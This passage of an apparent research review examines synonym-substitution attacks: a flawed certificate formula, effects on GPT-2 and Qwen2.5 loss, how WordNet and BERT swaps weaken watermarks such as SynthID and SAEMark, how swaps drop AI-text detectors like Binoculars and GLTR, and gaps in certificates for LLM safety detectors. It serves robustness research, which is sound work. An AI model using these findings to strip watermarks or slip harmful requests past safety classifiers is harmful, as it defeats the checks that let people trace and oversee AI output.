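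Liu and colleagues also report certificates for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, but the formula behind them contains an error. The formula is meant to give an upper limit on how much an attack can raise a document's average score over all masked copies. The proof multiplies this limit by the probability of a single masking pattern, although the average already accounts for that probability.

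The formula's limit is too low even for a two-word document. Each masked copy shows one of the two words, and the attacker changes one of them so that the score jumps from 0 to 1 whenever that word is visible. The average score rises by 0.5, but the formula allows at most 0.25. A passage of 58 words with 17 visible has more than 100 trillion masking patterns, so the limit is practically zero and almost any ranking would get a certificate. The drop in PRADA's success rate doesn't depend on this formula.

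## Do the same effects appear with large language models and text detectors?

None of the studies discussed here compares synonym sources on a current large language model used as a text classifier, whether prompted or fine-tuned. Most comparisons have been on BERT, RoBERTa or older networks. The evidence for larger models comes from related tasks: predicting text, detecting machine-written text and detecting watermarks. Among these, only a watermark experiment compared WordNet and BERT as synonym sources.

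### Synonyms compared with random words

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how six kinds of change to a text affect models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word). One kind replaced words with WordNet synonyms, and two others used random words and random tokens. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and two of Qwen2.5, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters.

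The table gives the loss of the smallest GPT-2 on 300 passages. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Nominal share changed | WordNet synonyms | Random words | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| 5% | 4.21 | 4.67 | 4.81 |
| 30% | 5.43 | 7.38 | 8.57 |
| 50% | 6.07 | 8.56 | 10.24 |

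At 30%, synonyms raised the loss by 1.51, which means the typical probability of a token fell to about a fifth of its original value. Random words raised the loss by 3.46, which means the probability fell to about a thirtieth.

Qwen2.5 was no more resistant to synonyms than the older GPT-2. At a 30% substitution rate, synonyms raised its loss by 0.04 more than GPT-2's, on average across the sizes tested, and random tokens raised it by 0.86 more. These comparisons are rough because the two families split text into tokens differently.

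A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a wrong label. The loss probably also reflects how unlikely the synonym itself is under the model, which can give "bailiwick" a low probability in a news story and still label the topic correctly. Unlike an attack, the synonym test didn't search for the most harmful swaps. Chan and colleagues did so in a separate test, but searched all tokens instead of only synonyms. At 30%, the tokens they found raised the loss of the larger Qwen2.5 to 9.80, compared with 8.61 for random tokens at the same positions.

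### Nominal and effective substitution rates

The percentages in the table are nominal rates. They give the share of the text selected for change, but a selected word stays as it is if the source has no replacement for it. The share that really changes is the effective rate:

effective rate = nominal rate × share of selected words that have a replacement

A random word is always available, but WordNet often has no synonym for a selected word, so part of the gap between synonyms and random words could come from the number of swaps. Interpolating between the 5% and 30% rows suggests that random words at a rate of about 12% would raise the loss as much as synonyms did at a nominal 30%. If WordNet had synonyms for only 40% of the selected words, the effective synonym rate would also be 12%, and each synonym would raise the loss as much as a random word. If it had synonyms for more of them, each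 synonym would raise the loss less.

### WordNet and BERT against watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model puts into its output so that a detector can recognise the text. Many schemes favour some tokens over others. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) introduced a scheme that instead favours certain sentence structures, such as the passive voice. They compared it with six other schemes on text from Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

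The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detector still recognised after synonym swaps. The detection threshold should wrongly flag about 2.3% of unmarked texts. Each figure comes from 100 texts.

| Watermark | 2B, WordNet | 2B, BERT | 9B, WordNet | 9B, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Unigram | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
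| SLAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SynthID | 85% | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| EWD | 100% | 98% | 95% | 6% |
| SAEMark | 11% | 27% | 11% | 10% |

For the first four schemes, the synonym source made almost no difference. Unigram, for example, favours one fixed half of the vocabulary. Neither WordNet nor BERT has access to the secret list of favoured words, so there is little reason for one source to avoid them more than the other. If 75% of the tokens in a 200-token text are favoured, and swaps replace 60 tokens with words that are favoured half the time, the text still has about 135 favoured tokens (140 × 0.75 + 60 × 0.5). An unmarked text of the same length would have about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.

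EWD's fall to 6% on the 9B model after BERT's swaps is the largest difference in the table, but it seems more likely to come from a problem with this particular test than from a special weakness to BERT's words. EWD also fell to 6% on that model when the researchers only changed the order of the sentences, while on the 2B model reordering left it at 100%.

WordNet substitutions weakened SynthID on the 9B model and SAEMark on the 2B model more than BERT substitutions did. Each figure is based on 100 texts, so the gap for SynthID is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. SAEMark recognised only 13% of the 9B model's texts before any swaps, so its 9B results are weak evidence about either source.

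Both attacks had a nominal rate of 30%, but they applied it differently. The WordNet attack gave every word a 30% chance of replacement and kept the original if it had no synonym. The BERT attack replaced 30% of the words that had at least four letters. Harel-Canada and Sahai note that the effective WordNet rate was well below 30%, and describe the BERT attack as more aggressive.

That doesn't quite follow, because BERT's 30% applies only to words of at least four letters. If a 200-word text has 110 such words, the BERT attack changes 33 of them, or 16.5% of the text. The WordNet attack would change the same number on average if 110 words had a synonym. Without counts of the actual swaps, we can't tell which attack changed more words, so the differences between the columns could come from the number of swaps as well as from the words used.

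BERT's swaps also lowered text quality more, according to a model trained to score responses. Harel-Canada and Sahai suggest that BERT tends to choose common but vaguer words. This agrees with the poor human ratings of BAE, which also hides the original word from BERT. However, the number of swaps may again have contributed.

### Detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text is a classifier with the labels "human" and "machine", and some detectors are large language models. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than six million texts, with 11 kinds of alteration. One of these replaces words with synonyms, which BERT predicts with the original word hidden and which are then filtered by part of speech and by similarity between static word vectors.

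For each detector, they chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts and measured the share of machine-written texts that it caught:

| Detector | What it is | Unaltered | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Measures how predictable the text is to language models | 79.6% | 43.5% |
| GLTR | Measures how predictable the text is to GPT-2 | 62.6% | 31.2% |
| GPTZero | Commercial detector | 66.5% | 61.0% |
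| RADAR | Fine-tuned language model with 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 67.5% |
| Originality | Commercial detector | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| RoBERTa | Classifier trained on GPT-2's output | 56.7% | 79.4% |

Performance fell most for the two detectors that measure predictability. They rely on machine-written text being more predictable than human text, and replacing the model's original word with a synonym usually makes the text less predictable.

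The closest evidence here on how synonym swaps affect a fine-tuned large language model comes from RADAR, a detector that lost only 3.4 points. RADAR may not be typical, since its developers trained it against a model that paraphrases text to avoid detection. The swaps also weren't chosen to fool a particular detector, unlike those of TextFooler or BERT-Attack, so the small loss doesn't show that RADAR would withstand synonyms chosen to fool it.

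Synonym swaps made the RoBERTa detector much better at catching machine-written text. Dugan and colleagues suggest this is because BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from about the same time and were trained on similar data. BERT's substitutes could then make a text look more like the machine-written examples the detector trained on. The detector also improved when T5, another model from that period, paraphrased the texts. Misspellings made the detector worse, so it doesn't simply flag any unusual text.

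If this explanation is right, the synonym source could determine whether a swap makes a machine-written text harder or easier to detect. WordNet's synonyms don't come from a language model, so they might not have the same effect on the RoBERTa detector. Running the detector on the same texts with WordNet swaps at the same effective rate would test this.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, did use two sources, taking synonyms from WordNet or from the language model LLaMA, but they discuss the results together as word substitution and draw no separate conclusions about each source. Detectors that measure predictability again did worst. Some scored close to zero on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, so they rated almost every altered machine-written text as more human than the real human texts. A watermark and one fine-tuned detector held up well.

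As the number of swaps increased, OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors got worse and then improved. Wang and colleagues suspect that detectors can start to recognise traces of the model that rewrote the text. That explanation would fit the RAID result, but it can't apply to WordNet's synonyms.

### What the 61.3% measures

A 2025 competition used RAID's texts and gave the teams the code for all 11 alterations. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that the competition's detectors caught 61.3% of machine-written texts with synonym swaps while wrongly flagging 5% of human texts. Only texts with paraphrases (60.6%) and lookalike characters (49.2%) were harder to detect.

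The figure is an average over 26 detectors, including four older ones that the organisers ran for comparison. On unaltered texts, the same 26 caught an average of 68.7%, so synonym swaps cost about 7 points. Most of this comes from just four detectors that don't train on labelled examples and instead judge a text by the probabilities that language models give it:

| Detector | Unaltered | Synonym swaps |
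|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC-5 | 74.5% | 22.7% |
| MOSAIC-4 | 75.2% | 28.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.0% | 43.5% |
| GLTR | 59.7% | 31.2% |

The other 22 detectors lost an average of only 1.4 points. One of them, the RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output, gained 24 points. Without it, the average loss was 2.6 points.

Dugan and colleagues conclude that synonym swaps remain difficult even for teams with the code. The average only weakly supports this, because not every detector used the code. One team didn't train on RAID, and MOSAIC used no supervised training. The two best teams caught between 96% and 99% of the texts with synonym swaps.

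The teams could train on swaps from the same program that produced the test swaps. The competition didn't test whether a detector trained on BERT's swaps also recognises texts with synonyms from WordNet or counter-fitted vectors.

Some of the detectors' success may also have come from features other than word choice. In RAID, the machine-written recipes had numbered steps and the human ones didn't, and a synonym swap doesn't remove the numbering. When the organisers removed the most obvious differences of this kind, the score of a RoBERTa detector fell from 92.7% to 89.7%.

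Researchers still test detectors on RAID's synonym swaps. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026) uses RAID as the main robustness test for its detector, but the detector's training data also includes altered texts from RAID. A high score on the benchmark's synonym swaps would therefore not show that the detector resists swaps from other synonym sources.

### Certificates for language-model safety detectors

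A safety detector classifies requests to a language model as harmful or harmless. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify such detectors by averaging their output over randomly altered versions of a request. They mention SAFER's random synonyms as earlier work, but they mask tokens at random or replace them with random tokens, so their certificates don't depend on a synonym list.

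With masking, the certificate uses the strict worst-case reasoning that RanMASK's condition lacks. Suppose the defence hides each token with probability β, and p is the detector's average score for "harmful" on masked copies of the original request. After an attacker changes d tokens, the average is at least

p − (1 − β^d)

If p is 0.99 and β is 0.9, the lower bound is 0.99 − 0.469 = 0.521 after six replacements and 0.468 after seven. With a threshold of 0.5, the certificate covers any six replacements.

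Chen and colleagues used random replacement tokens to certify a detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. Like RanMASK's guarantee, theirs covers any replacement, even one that makes a harmful request harmless.

They report a higher average of 6.41 tokens for a detector built on Llama-3-8B, but this guarantee covers only changes to a suffix after the request, not synonym swaps within the request.

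Even a certificate that covers two token changes may not cover two synonym swaps, because one word can consist of several tokens. The certificates also compare requests of equal length, position by position. If a two-token synonym replaces a one-token word, every later token moves along by one place, so a single swap can count as many changes.
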